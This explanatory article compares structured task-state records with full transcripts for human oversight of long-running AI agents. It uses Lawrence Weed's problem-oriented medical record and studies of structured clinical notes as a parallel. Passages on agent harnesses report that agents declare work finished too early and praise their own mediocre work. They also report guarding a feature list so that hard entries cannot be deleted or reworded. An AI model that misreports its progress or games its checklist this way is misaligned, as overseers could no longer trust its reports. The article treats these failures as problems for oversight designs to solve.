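# Structured task records versus transcripts for overseeing AI agents

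## What is the difference between a transcript and a record of task state?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it finishes or somebody stops it. Companies now give agents jobs that last hours or days. Software logs every step, and the log of a single job can fill thousands of pages, more than the person responsible for the work is likely to read. One proposed remedy is a structured task record, a short document with fixed headings for the goal, the limits, the progress so far and any unresolved problems. The agent or the software around it keeps the record up to date. Doctors have argued over a similar document since the 1960s, when the American physician Lawrence Weed proposed organising patients' charts around a numbered list of problems. In both fields, people want to know whether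 the short document makes long work easier to check, hand over and correct, or only gives them something neat to read.

### Agents, harnesses and context windows

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A program outside the model, which engineers call the harness, runs this loop. The model receives text, returns text and keeps nothing afterwards; OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". So the harness has to send the earlier messages again with every request. It also runs the commands the model outputs and stores the files and logs.

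The context window is the most text that a model can take in at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* listed a one-million-token window for all five Claude models on it, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) separates three meanings of "long-running": planning over many dependent steps, a process that stays active for hours or days, and an assistant whose memory outlives any one task. The active process is what fills a transcript, because it may call the model thousands of times. The evaluation group METR publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which measures how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). People often mistake this for the time an agent can work alone.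 Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than the expert, so the horizon is a poor guide to how long an overseer's log will be.

### Why the transcript outgrows its readers

A transcript is the full chronological log of a run: messages, the model's written reasoning, tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the transcript a session and defines it as an "append-only log of everything that happened", meaning that the harness adds lines and never removes any.

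In *Parsing the Stream*, Salesforce researchers Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) measured the logs of twelve of their own working sessions, which totaled 112 megabytes. The median log was about 11 megabytes, or six million tokens. That is six times the million-token context window, and more than 3,000 pages at 3,000 characters per page. The researchers chose these sessions for their size, so an ordinary one is smaller, and a good part of each file is machine formatting that a human reader would skip. But even a tenth of the median log would fill more than 300 pages.

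*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute, examines a larger case, in which an agent had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, each of which took on part of the job. A human operator sent 57 messages. The run produced 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work, so someone who read the lead agent's entire log would still have missed most of what happened.

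The reader here is the overseer, the person or model that checks an agent's work and can stop or redirect it. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this work takes scarce expertise, because the overseer has to connect events far apart in the log, and that the hours available for review cannot grow as fast as the volume of text. The evidence for one decision may also be in several places. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a data set. This may be sensible, but it changes which population the analysis describes, and the traces of the choice are scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

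People struggle with raw logs. In the user study *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants who had an ordinary chat log judged the agent's run correctly in fewer than a third of sessions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants missed small errors with large effects in a wordy step-by-step display. Some of the software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) had mostly given up watching closely and treated an unusually long run as a sign that something had gone wrong.

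The agent also has trouble using its own transcript, even well before the context window is full. Models recall information less accurately as the amount of text in the window grows, which engineers call context rot. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested a related problem. They gave a model a chain of 120 files, each containing a number and the name of the next file, and asked for the total of the numbers. With its whole history in view, the model got the total right in 8 of 30 runs, although that history was only about 33,000 tokens long. When they added a single instruction, to write a short note at every step, it got the total right in all 30. The exact figures may not hold in other settings, because the researchers had switched off the model's extended reasoning and had developed the task alongside their own software. Still, the model had every number it needed in both conditions, and what it lacked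 in the failing runs was a current total.

When a window fills up, the harness usually performs compaction, replacing the older part of the text with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The paper-writing run went through eight compactions. Anthropic warns that compaction can discard a detail whose importance only becomes clear later, and the discarded messages can be recovered only if the harness has stored them elsewhere. The summary may not help an overseer either. In OpenAI's version for developers, the item that carries the agent's state forward is encrypted, and the company says it is not meant for people to interpret.

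Better models may shrink the agent's half of this problem. Anthropic built context resets into a harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as its context window filled, then found that Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this. In June 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens. However, the same announcement reported that access to stored notes improved Fable 5's play in a card game three times as much as it improved the older Opus 4.8's, so stronger models may benefit more from a record. Better models do not shrink the overseer's half of the problem in the same way, because they do not make people read faster.

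### What a task-state record contains

A task-state record is a short, regularly updated document with fixed fields for goal, limits, progress, open problems, risks and next step. An invented example shows how it relates to the transcript, and it will serve for the whole of what follows. An agent has four days, Wednesday to Saturday, to move a company's billing data to a new database. It must not alter live customer records before the backup on Friday night. On Thursday afternoon the transcript, by now more than 41,000 lines long, contains this:

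```
41207  14:02:11  call       new_db: count rows in invoices
41208  14:02:12  result     1,204,551
41209  14:02:40  call       live_db: count rows in invoices
41210  14:02:43  result     1,204,967
41211  14:03:05  reasoning  416 rows missing. All have an empty currency
                            field, which new_db rejects. Simplest fix:
                            set it to EUR in live_db and copy again.
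41212  14:03:31  reasoning  live_db is off limits until Friday's backup.
                            Fill in EUR during the copy instead.
41213  14:04:02  call       edit copy_invoices.py (6 lines added)
41214  14:09:47  call       run copy_invoices.py on the missing rows
41215  14:11:20  result     416 rows written to new_db
```

A few minutes later, the matching record might look like this. The right-hand column holds evidence pointers, which link an entry to the part of the transcript or output that supports it.

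| Field | Entry on Thursday at 14:15 | Evidence pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move all billing data to the new database by Saturday, 20:00 | line 1 |
| Limits | No change to live customer records before the backup on Friday, 22:00 | line 1 |
| Progress | All 1,204,967 invoices copied; payments not started | lines 41208, 41210, 41215 |
| Open problems | 416 invoices had no currency; the copy gives them euros, which nobody has confirmed | lines 41211–41215 |
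| Risks | Customers who pay in another currency will get wrong bills after the switch | line 41211 |
| Next step | Ask the finance team about the 416; start on payments | none |

A free-text summary (ordinary prose with no required fields) could be just as short. "All invoices are now in the new database after a small fix for missing currencies, and payments are next" is a fair account of the afternoon, but it leaves out the guess about euros, and a reader couldn't tell that anything was missing. With fixed fields, an agent that leaves out the guess has to leave "Open problems" empty or write "none" there, and an overseer can challenge that. The heading prompts the agent to answer but doesn't ensure that the answer is true.

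A dashboard of counts has the opposite weakness. It might accurately show 100% of invoices copied, no errors and 1,900 tool calls, but omit the goal, the Friday limit and the euros. Counts also need interpretation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp built an alarm to catch floods of tool calls, and it went off on real sessions where the work required heavy tool use.

The agent based the Progress entry on adding 416 to an earlier count, and never recounted the invoices after the copy. The result is probably right, but a duplicate or a failed write would make it a false entry, meaning one that says something happened or is true when it didn't or isn't. An overseer could use the pointers to detect the error.

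Real systems differ in which fields the record has and how they are filled. The agent may write the record, the harness may calculate it from the transcript by fixed rules, or each claim may have to pass a separate test before it is recorded. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a record similar to the billing record, used by agents that investigate security alerts. The lead agent keeps a journal in which each entry has a type, such as decision, finding or question, and can cite the evidence behind it.

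### Audit, handoff and correction

People ask three jobs of such a record, and it is easy to slide from evidence about one to a conclusion about another.

Audit means finding out what happened and whether it was right. Suppose the database manager wants to know whether the agent has changed any live customer record. The manager can find out by searching the transcript for every write command sent to the live database, provided that the transcript is complete. An entry in the task record that reads "no changes made" is not enough. For an audit, the record serves mostly as an index to the transcript, so it is of little use unless its pointers work. Separately, someone who knows the customers has to judge whether euros were a reasonable choice.

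In a handoff, unfinished work passes to another person or agent, or to the same agent with an emptied context. Osmani, borrowing from Anthropic, compares this to a software project staffed in shifts by engineers who arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Whoever takes over the billing job needs to know the next step and, above all, the Friday rule. At line 41211, the easiest repair for the missing currencies was to edit the live records, and the agent rejected it only because that rule was still in its context. If a compaction summary omits the rule, an agent working from that summary has no reason to avoid the easy repair. Osmani counts this among the unsolved problems of long runs: the original goal is summarised repeatedly and loses something each time.

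An error gets corrected only if somebody sees it in time and acts. The finance team can sort out 416 currencies in about an hour on Friday, but by Monday the wrong bills may have gone out. Even a perfect audit the following week would find the mistake too late to prevent the damage. A record that displays the problem every day doesn't help either if nobody is responsible for responding to it.

The jobs also call for different contents. A successor works best from a short document about what comes next, with dead ends mostly left out. An auditor may need those dead ends, including the repair that the agent considered and rejected. An auditor who has the transcript can also catch a false entry, while a successor who has only the record will build on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that an overseer who approves steps during the run has to keep the agent's goals, current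 state and past actions in mind at once, and finds that present interfaces do not support this. A record with the right fields might, but that has to be tested in experiments.

### Why medicine is a useful comparison, and where it breaks down

Hospital care resembles long agent work in ways that matter for record-keeping. A case can last for weeks or years and involve many doctors and nurses, each relying on what earlier ones wrote. Auditors read the chart to judge the care, and insurers read it to decide what to pay, so its writers have reasons to care about more than accuracy. People in medicine have also had decades to see what happens when institutions require a particular format.

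The main difference is that an agent's work usually leaves a transcript to check the record against, while a clinician's work leaves no complete transcript. If a chart lists a lung examination, the chart may be the only evidence that anyone performed it, and a researcher who doubts the entry needs a recording or an observer in the room. With an agent, anyone who has access to the transcript can compare the Progress entry with line 41215, so false entries should be far easier to catch and count than in patients' charts. But an omission can do more harm in an agent's record, because an agent with an emptied context has only what the harness supplies, while a doctor who returns to a patient remembers something about them.

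A transcript can be incomplete. A harness may discard messages after compaction. Sub-agents may keep separate logs, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp left out of the condensed view they built for overseers. OpenAI returns a model's reasoning to developers in encrypted form by default. On such a system, lines 41211 and 41212 of the billing transcript could be unreadable, and the overseer would see an agent add six lines to a script with no reason given.

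## How does the problem-oriented medical record work, and is it better than free text?

Like an agent's transcript, the hospital charts that Lawrence Weed wanted to replace listed entries in the order that things happened, and staff didn't have to state which illness an entry was about. *For Whom the Note Scrolls* (Wise, 2024) recounts that Weed, as a professor at Yale in the 1950s, came to think that his trainees' "chaotic" notes were bad for their thinking and for their patients. *Medical Records that Guide and Teach* (Weed, 1968) urged doctors to organise the record better, give more work to staff who were not doctors and take computers seriously. Medical schools adopted his new record within a few years, before anybody had shown that it worked.

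### What Weed objected to

Weed explained his complaint in a 1971 lecture at Emory University, transcribed in HIStalk's *Larry Weed Internal Medicine Grand Rounds Transcript* (2022). In front of the audience, he leafed through a chart he had borrowed from the clinic that morning, looking for a list of the patient's problems. An early sheet mentioned an addiction to phenobarbital, a sedative. Further on he found a stroke and severe anxiety, then x-rays of her hip, shoulder and hand that neither condition explained, then chronic lung disease. Blood tests pointed to yet another problem. He estimated she had at least ten problems, and he couldn't be sure he had found them all.

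The chart was hard to read because the clinic filed papers by where they came from, which Weed called a source-oriented record. An x-ray of an ear went next to an x-ray of a hip. An order sheet might list penicillin without showing whether it was for the ear, the lungs or the bladder. Progress notes mixed several illnesses together, or consisted of a phrase like "doing well", by which a heart specialist might mean only that the heart was better.

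Treating a patient's problems separately could injure her. Weed described a patient who takes amitriptyline for depression and guanethidine for high blood pressure. Amitriptyline weakens the effect of guanethidine, so if one doctor stops the amitriptyline and another raises the dose of guanethidine, her blood pressure may collapse. Either decision could look reasonable to a doctor who knew about only one of her two problems.

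Weed concluded that nobody could properly audit such a chart. He also made the much larger claim that the structure of the data determines the quality of the care. Most of the later argument has been about whether a well-organised chart makes anyone a better doctor or is only quicker to search.

### The four parts of the record

Weed's format starts with a data base, meaning a fixed set of questions, examinations and tests for every patient of a given kind. A list of problems can only be as complete as the information behind it, and in Weed's experience the amount of information collected depended on how busy the intern was. One intern might ask five questions about allergies and another 55. Weed's own clinic tried a questionnaire of 32 questions, with assistants taking the basic measurements, which took nine to eleven minutes in all. A patient with a nail in the foot got a much shorter version.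 Weed said the doctors had been missing an average of 5.2 problems per patient, but he didn't tell the audience how he had counted.

A data base can also grow too long. Froom (1977), in *An Integrated Medical Record and Data System for Primary Care*, described a 17-page form that one group had devised for every hospital admission. He asked whether its length improved care or just made the important facts harder to find.

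The doctor uses the data base to draw up a numbered and dated problem list, which sits at the front of the chart. Weed defined a problem as anything that needs treatment or investigation, and he included social problems. He would tolerate disagreement about how to treat heart failure, but wanted hospitals to be "ruthless" with doctors who let the list go out of date. A surgeon about to pin a broken hip should be able to see within seconds that the patient's first problem is heart failure.

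Each problem then gets its own plan, which covers what to find out, how to treat it and what to tell the patient. Weed wanted every order in the chart to be attached to a problem. If an order for penicillin were attached to an ear infection, for example, a nurse would know what it was for and could ask why another doctor treated ear infections differently.

The last part is the progress notes. Each note is labeled with the number and title of one problem and has four sections: subjective, objective, assessment and plan (SOAP). Where measurements change quickly, staff add a flow sheet, a table of repeated readings.

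The billing record in the previous section follows only some of this. It has one field for all open problems and one for all next steps, so a reader has to work out which step belongs to which problem. That's easy with one open problem, but by Saturday the agent might have fifteen. Weed's numbering would group the 416 missing currencies, the edit to the copying script and the question for the finance team under one heading.

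### Why a problem is listed only at the level understood so far

Weed allowed only four kinds of entry on the problem list, which Kaplan (2007) quotes in *Clear Writing, Clear Thinking and the Disappearing Art of the Problem List*: a diagnosis, a physiological finding such as heart failure, a symptom or physical sign such as shortness of breath, and an abnormal test result. The doctor describes each problem as precisely as the evidence supports and puts guesses in the plan, as things to test.

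Froom gives the standard example. A patient has abdominal pain, and the doctor suspects an ulcer of the duodenum, the first stretch of the intestine. The doctor writes "abdominal pain" on the list. The doctor adds "duodenal ulcer" only after seeing the ulcer through an endoscopy (a camera passed down the throat), and then gives "abdominal pain" a date of resolution.

At Emory, Weed told of an intern who objected that he could hardly write "funny looking EKG" as a problem. Weed said that he should, if that was all he understood about the patient's heart tracing. The next person would ask what was funny about it, look, and change the entry to "U waves", small extra bumps in the tracing. A specialist who heard "U waves" over the telephone at midnight could ask for a potassium test straight away, but could not have chosen a test from "a little heart disease".

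The rule also stops a negative test from closing a case. Weed found "rule out diabetes" on a problem list and asked the doctor what the actual problem was, but the doctor couldn't remember. If the sugar test came back normal, the team would tick the item off and send the patient home, even though she still had whatever had made somebody suspect diabetes.

The problem list's place at the top of the chart makes accurate entries useful, but it also draws attention to overstated ones, which can last for years. In Schwartz and Schreiner's *Remembering the Classics*, the physician Mark Schreiner writes that the first item on his own problem list was "history of thyroid cancer". Surgeons had removed a benign lump, in which the laboratory happened to find tiny cancers that never needed treatment. Doctors kept starting appointments by asking about his cancer.

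The rule applies to agents with little change. "416 invoices have no currency" is a finding that anyone can confirm in the billing transcript. "416 euro invoices have lost their label" is a diagnosis, and a successor who read it would see no reason to ask the finance team anything.

### One SOAP note, step by step

Suppose Froom's patient also has arthritis, listed as problem 2. A note from before the endoscopy might look like this invented example:

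| Problem 4: abdominal pain | Entry for Monday |
|---|---|
| Subjective | Burning pain above the navel for three weeks, worst at night, better after food. Takes aspirin daily for arthritis (problem 2). |
| Objective | Tender above the navel. Blood count normal. No blood in the stool. |
| Assessment | Probably an ulcer, perhaps from the aspirin. Gallstones possible. Nothing proven. |
| Plan | Find out: endoscopy on Thursday. Treat: antacid, stop aspirin. Tell the patient: why the aspirin has to stop; come back at once if stools turn black. |

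The subjective part of the note is what the patient reports, and the objective part is what the doctor and the laboratory found. The assessment is an interpretation of both, and the plan follows from it. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* describes this order as steps from raw data to knowledge to a decision. A colleague who disagrees with the plan can go back through the note and find the step where the disagreement starts. For example, they might accept that the tenderness is real but think the pain sounds more like gallstones.

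On Thursday the endoscopy shows an ulcer, so the problem's title changes from "abdominal pain" to "ulcer". If the endoscopy had shown nothing, the next note would still be about abdominal pain, and someone would still have to explain the pain.

Separating findings from interpretation would also have helped with the billing record, where the agent got its invoice total by adding the 416 new rows to an earlier count. A SOAP note would put those two numbers under "objective" and the total under "assessment", where readers expect inferences and might ask for a recount.

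The note also has a weakness. Stopping the aspirin treats problem 4 but may well make problem 2 worse. Unless the doctor writes the change under both numbers, the arthritis notes will still list a drug the patient no longer takes.

### Adoption before evidence

Within five years the format had inspired more than 250 articles, books and letters, nearly all favourable. Froom reports that 82% of medical schools in a survey were teaching it by 1972. *Problem-oriented documentation* (Altman, Lin and Earnest, 2023) cites the same survey but gives 73% of American schools by 1973, so the exact share is uncertain, though it was clearly a large majority. The Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, made the format compulsory.

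Froom could find only two studies that had compared the problem-oriented record with the older kind of chart. One timed people auditing both kinds, and the other looked at the care of anaemia before and after a hospital changed over. Neither found an advantage. Froom, who liked the format, called its acceptance without evidence "extraordinary". He also worried that it would soon be too late to test the format, because young doctors were learning no other and there would be no old charts left for comparison.

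He expected the older format to disappear, but in a 1973 survey by the American Hospital Association, only 15% of hospitals had at least one department that used the new format throughout, and another 26% had partly adopted it. The association delayed publishing the results because hospitals defined the format so differently. Almost fifty years later, Altman and colleagues found that primary care doctors in their Colorado health system used the problem-oriented tool in their charting software for fewer than 10% of visit plans. After the team built a version that needed fewer clicks and trained people on it, use rose to 55% of primary care visits and 28% of all outpatient visits. The new tool was optional, so bad software probably explains much of the earlier low use.

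Kaplan, a hospital doctor at Duke University, describes how the problem list deteriorated even where people kept one. Trainees had begun to organise their notes by organ. One patient with ordinary pneumonia had fever listed under infectious disease, low oxygen under lungs and a high white cell count under blood, but no heading said "pneumonia". In another case, doctors used a clever series of tests to work out that a young woman had inflammation around the heart caused by lupus, an immune disease. They treated her successfully, but the discharge summary gave her final diagnosis as "fever and dyspnea" (breathlessness). Kaplan had no figures on how common this was and relied on what he had seen at two institutions. But his examples show that a note can put every finding under a heading and still omit the diagnosis. An agent's record with headings for "old database", "new database" and "copy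 script" would split up the problem of the missing currencies in much the same way.

Weed thought paper would never be enough. His group built a computer system, the Problem-Oriented Medical Information System (PROMIS), in which staff entered data by touching choices on a screen. Froom reports that staff entered 99% of the data this way in early tests, at a quoted cost of $5 per hospital bed per day. The developers expected to recover this cost through fewer tests, shorter stays and fewer drug reactions, but Froom said these savings still needed to be confirmed.

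PROMIS never spread. *What has Changed after Dr. Lawrence Weed's paper in 1968* (Takeda, 1999) reports that doctors were used to jotting a few words during a visit and writing the story up afterwards, and that they disliked sorting their data by problem. The system also gave detailed treatment advice, which some found too authoritarian. Its failure to spread is weak evidence against structured records for agents, because a harness can refuse to continue until the model has filled in every field, whereas a hospital could not enforce that rule on its surgeons for long.

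### Goldfinger, Feinstein and the reply

The two notable dissents appeared in 1973. Stephen Goldfinger described himself as a believer, but he began his critique, which Schwartz and Schreiner quote at length, by arguing that the format organises information about care without making the care good. He thought Weed's followers paid too little attention to whether the data were accurate. He also disliked the diagram of arrows leading from data base to problem list to plan, and proposed writing "C.J.", for clinical judgment, beside every arrow. A doctor with poor judgment could fill in all four parts of the record correctly and still treat the wrong disease.

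Feinstein (1973) discussed the subject in twelve pages in *The problems of the "problem-oriented medical record"*. Froom lists the drawbacks that the two critics saw between them. The format put too much weight on style and encouraged doctors to consider a problem apart from the whole patient. Doctors had to enter the same facts under several problems, as with the aspirin, and the writing took time away from patients. The format also lacked a standard vocabulary, so two doctors could list the same illness under different names.

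Weed answered the complaint about the whole patient by telling doctors to work through each problem in depth, then go back to the complete list and consider the problems together. No field in the format requires that second step, so a tired doctor can skip it without leaving a gap on the page. Weed was less patient with colleagues who said that lists and numbers would kill the art of medicine. He replied that art was discipline, and that no violinist tells a conductor that rehearsing a passage thirty times interferes with his art.

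Goldfinger's most serious objection was that some information never reaches the chart. Patients give ambiguous answers, and doctors are tempted to forget a physical sign that doesn't fit. An auditor can't tell how much is missing from the record, however neatly it is arranged. This objection is close to unanswerable in medicine because there is no transcript to consult.

The defenders replied that hospitals had only half adopted the format. In an editorial beside Goldfinger's article, three of Weed's allies, Hurst, Walker and Hall, compared the format to a car. Owners can't leave out essential parts and expect it to run, and they can't blame the car if they keep it in the garage. They meant that the record existed so that somebody could audit it and correct any faults they found. Walker later also argued that the anaemia study hadn't tested Weed's system, because the hospital had used the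 new format for only four months and had no defined data base. Froom thought he was probably right.

The hospital survey supports the defenders' claim that partial use was common, but their reply can excuse almost any disappointing result. It also supports the sceptics who told Froom's generation that any improvement came from the enthusiasm and close supervision of Weed's followers. Weed's own account of converting his first hospital suggests the same. He cancelled every conference and ward round that wasn't about specific patients' problems, and the staff worked on the charts from six in the morning until midnight, seven days a week. With that much attention, care might have improved under any format.

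### Do structured notes get better marks?

Later researchers have mostly asked doctors to grade notes. Several have used QNOTE, which scores each element of a note, such as allergies, assessment or plan, on a scale from 0 to 100 for qualities like clarity and completeness. Ebbers, Kool and colleagues (2022) used it at two Dutch cancer centres that had moved from electronic free text to electronic forms (*The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality*). Jamieson, Ailon and colleagues (2017) compared handwritten notes with a partly structured electronic form (*An electronic documentation system improves the quality of admission notes*). In *Electronic health records improve clinical note quality*, sixteen doctors graded outpatient notes written before a change to electronic records, after the change, and five years later.

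| Study | Notes graded | Older format | Newer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebbers and colleagues | 288 | 64.4 | 77.2 |
| Jamieson and colleagues | 42 | 69 | 90 |
| *Electronic health records improve clinical note quality* | 300 | 52.0 | 61.2, then 80.4 after five years |

Scores rose in all three studies, but only Ebbers and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of structure, because both sets of their notes were electronic. The other two studies' results also include the effect of moving from paper to electronic notes. In the five-year study, about two thirds of the gain came after the hospital had switched, so something besides the switch itself was improving the notes.

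Ebbers and colleagues report a gain of 12.8 points, or 20% of the starting score. Eight of the eleven elements improved, but the medication list, the physical findings and the plan of care did not improve by a statistically significant amount. The score for allergies and drug reactions rose from 25.6 to 84.7, presumably because the form prompts for them and busy doctors forget them when writing free text. The problem list scored only 39 even on the new forms.

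The structured notes were also 45% longer for first visits and 53% longer for follow-ups, yet the graders rated them as more concise. Ebbers and colleagues take this to mean that the extra words were useful. Structure doesn't have to make notes longer. UCLA Health's *Study shows doctors record better notes after using best-practices program* reports a trial in which doctors wrote better and shorter notes after researchers prompted them to include only what mattered that day and limited copying from earlier notes.

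Several limitations make the Dutch result somewhat less convincing. At one centre, the newer notes were written six years after the older ones, and other things may have changed in that time. It is reassuring that scores also rose at the other centre, where the gap was about a year or less. Graders scored notes from the other hospital rather than their own, but they could easily tell a form from free text. QNOTE also scores notes element by element, which favours notes written from a list of elements.

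Jamieson and colleagues had the strongest design, a randomised crossover trial in which each of 21 authors contributed one electronic and one handwritten note. The free-text parts of the electronic notes were better than the handwritten ones (93 against 78 for the history of the illness) and nearly twice as long, contrary to the worry that forms make doctors write badly. Typing may explain much of the difference, but the headings in the electronic notes did not stop the doctors from writing good prose.

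Saaristo, Ukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Computer-generated structured electronic medical records are preferable to conventional medical records*, did hide the format from the graders. At a Finnish emergency department, 99 patients with acute abdominal pain each had two examinations. First, an emergency doctor who did not know about the study examined the patient and dictated a note as usual. Then a researcher, either a surgeon in training or a medical student, examined the same patient using a program that required answers to set questions and turned them into ordinary sentences. Three senior surgeons graded both notes.

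Graders rated the structure of the program's note as similar or better in 98 cases and its readability as similar or better in 85. They found unnecessary information in 48% of the dictated accounts of the current illness and in 3% of the program's. However, "similar or better" favours the program because it includes every tie. When Saaristo and colleagues compared average grades, the differences in structure, readability and the account of the current illness were not statistically significant. For patients with an inflamed gallbladder, the program's medical history was worse than the dictated one in 7 of 13 cases.

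Another flaw in the comparison is that different people wrote the two notes. The emergency doctors were in the middle of a shift, while the researchers had come to do a study and may have been more careful. It's still striking that a medical student using the program could write notes that often matched or beat those of experienced doctors.

The graders in Finland read prose in both cases, so whatever advantage the program had came from requiring answers to the same questions every time, not from displaying them in fields. A designer of agent records could do the same by having the harness require answers about limits, open problems and risks, then show them to the overseer as a paragraph.

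### What prose carries and fields drop

*Data from clinical notes* (Rosenbloom, Denny and colleagues, 2011) describes a conflict between structure, which makes data easy to reuse, and what it calls expressivity, the freedom to say what was particular about a case. It recommends letting clinicians choose how to record each note according to the work and the note's content. Where a hospital needs reusable data, it can ask for structured entries or have software extract the data from prose afterwards. Extraction has become much more practical since 2011 because language models are good at it.

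In an earlier interview study, *Cognitive factors influencing perceptions of clinical documentation tools* (2007), sixteen doctors and nurse practitioners described five things that made them like or dislike a charting tool. Two of these were expressivity and structure, so clinicians seem to want both. Participants in *Quality of outpatient clinical notes* said that a good note explains things and maintains the "continuity of story" from one part of a patient's care to the next.

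In *Exploring Physicians' Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* (2025), Golburean, Pedersen and colleagues studied fourteen doctors in the surgical department of a Norwegian university hospital, which had changed to a more structured system in November 2022. They watched twelve of the doctors at work for about 44 hours in total and interviewed ten. Most of the doctors liked templates for routine operations because they saved time and reminded them of details such as the plate used and the length of the screws. For unusual operations, they found that templates required irrelevant information. Many still preferred free text wherever the system allowed it. One said that the only way to get an overview of a patient's history was to find a note in which somebody had "written something reasonable".

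Sometimes the system had no place for an important fact. One doctor needed to record the location of a fatty lump beneath the tissue that covers the muscle, but the menu let doctors give a location for an ordinary fatty lump and not for this kind. The doctor typed the location into the daily notes instead, so a surgeon who read only the coded entry would not have known where to cut.

The doctors also distrusted the structured lists because they knew their colleagues seldom filled them in. One complained that a patient "looks healthy on paper" while the old system showed many illnesses. This weakens one of the best arguments for fixed fields, that a blank or a "none" gives the overseer something to challenge. In Norway, an empty list could mean that the patient had no other illnesses or that nobody had entered them, and doctors had to read the old notes to find out. For an agent's record,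 the harness could at least require an explicit "none" with a pointer to the check that supports it.

Prose is best at showing how facts connect, as the euro decision in the billing job illustrates. The agent could have repaired the live records, but that would have broken the Friday rule, so it filled in euros during the copy, which is safe for the live data but may be wrong for some customers. That sentence covers the limits, the progress, the open problem and the risk. If it were split among four fields, each entry could still be true, but the words "but" and "so" would disappear, along with the agent's reason for choosing a repair that looks worse. Free text also has a drawback: in Norway, some doctors admitted that important facts got lost when a patient had many notes. A short explanation under each numbered problem would keep the reasons and make them easy to find, and Weed's assessment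 section is a natural place for it.

### Better notes and better care

None of these grading studies followed the patients. Saaristo and colleagues hypothesize that clearer notes will reduce delays in treatment and prevent harm, but they measured neither. A better note can help a patient only if it is accurate and another person reads it and acts differently as a result. The anaemia study looked at care directly and found no appreciable change, although its weaknesses leave the question open.

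Graders also could not check the notes against what had happened. When the Dutch score for allergies rose by 59 points, the notes had become more complete, but a grader at another hospital could not tell whether a doctor had asked each patient about allergies or had clicked "none known" to get to the next screen.

Better-organised notes can be less accurate. Ebbers and colleagues mention a small earlier trial in which doctors wrote outpatient notes with either a traditional template or an improved one. Overall quality was the same. The notes from the improved template were better organised but less accurate and less useful.

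## How do long-running agents keep a record of their task?

An agent's record can be well organised and still wrong, so it matters who writes it and whether anyone checks it. A record written by the agent includes the model's own opinion of its progress, while one computed by the harness does not. A checked record includes a claim only after a separate test or verifier has accepted it. Many systems combine these methods, so an overseer needs to know which one produced each line.

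### Records that the agent writes

The simplest records are ordinary files in the folder where the agent works. Osmani thinks anyone can build a basic long-running agent in an evening with a short script and one structured file. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes a fuller design prompted by two failures. When engineers asked Claude for something large, such as a copy of the claude.ai website, it tried to build everything at once and often ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, Claude had to guess what the half-written code was for. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that much of the app worked, and declare the job done.

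The harness therefore gives the first session a different prompt from all the others. This first session, the initializer, writes a script that starts the app, opens a progress file, and saves a first version of the code in git, a program that keeps every earlier version. It also expands the user's request into a list of features. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 entries, and every one started out as failing. In the same format, an entry for the billing job might look like this:

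```
{
  "category": "data",
  "description": "The new database holds every invoice",
  "steps": [
    "Count the invoices in live_db",
    "Count the invoices in new_db",
    "Compare the two totals"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

In every later session, the agent starts with an empty context. It reads the progress file and the git history to find out the state of the project, then picks one feature and builds it. It tests the feature in a browser, as a user would, and saves the code. If the feature works, the agent changes "passes" to true, and it leaves an update for the next session.

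The progress file is a running log, while the feature list has fixed fields. panqiwei notes in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇* that the coding agent may change only the "passes" field, so it may not finish a list of 200 features by deleting or rewording the hard ones. Anthropic chose JSON, a strict format of named fields, because agents are less likely to make stray edits to it than to Markdown, which is lightly formatted prose. The list also helps keep agents from stopping too early, because an agent starting a new session is unlikely to think the product is finished when 140 entries are marked "false".

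This setup is weak because the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. In a follow-up published in March 2026, Anthropic reported that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. In the newer harness, a planner agent turns a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator agent builds the app, and an evaluator agent clicks through the running app to look for faults. In one run, the planner expanded a one-sentence request for a retro video game maker into 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work.

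Before each round, the generator and the evaluator agree on a "sprint contract". The generator writes a file proposing what it will build and how to test it, the evaluator replies in that file or a new one, and they continue until they agree. The contract for the third round of the game maker had 27 criteria. The planner deliberately leaves technical detail out of its specification, because a mistake there would spread to everything built afterwards.

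Anthropic later dropped the rounds and their contracts when Claude Opus 4.6 proved able to work coherently without them. It kept the planner and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The engineer who made these changes judged each part by whether the finished app got worse without it. That is a sensible test for a product, but it doesn't measure whether a part helps people oversee the agent. An overseer can use a contract to see what "done" meant before anybody had a reason to lower the standard, so contracts may be worth keeping even if the model no longer needs them.

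### Records that the harness computes

The harness runs every command, so with a complete log it can work out much about the task without input from the model. Anthropic now stores the log separately from the harness and the context window. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. The model can also retrieve part of the log, such as the few events before a particular action. This makes a short summary less risky, because the agent can look up a missing detail if something prompts it to.

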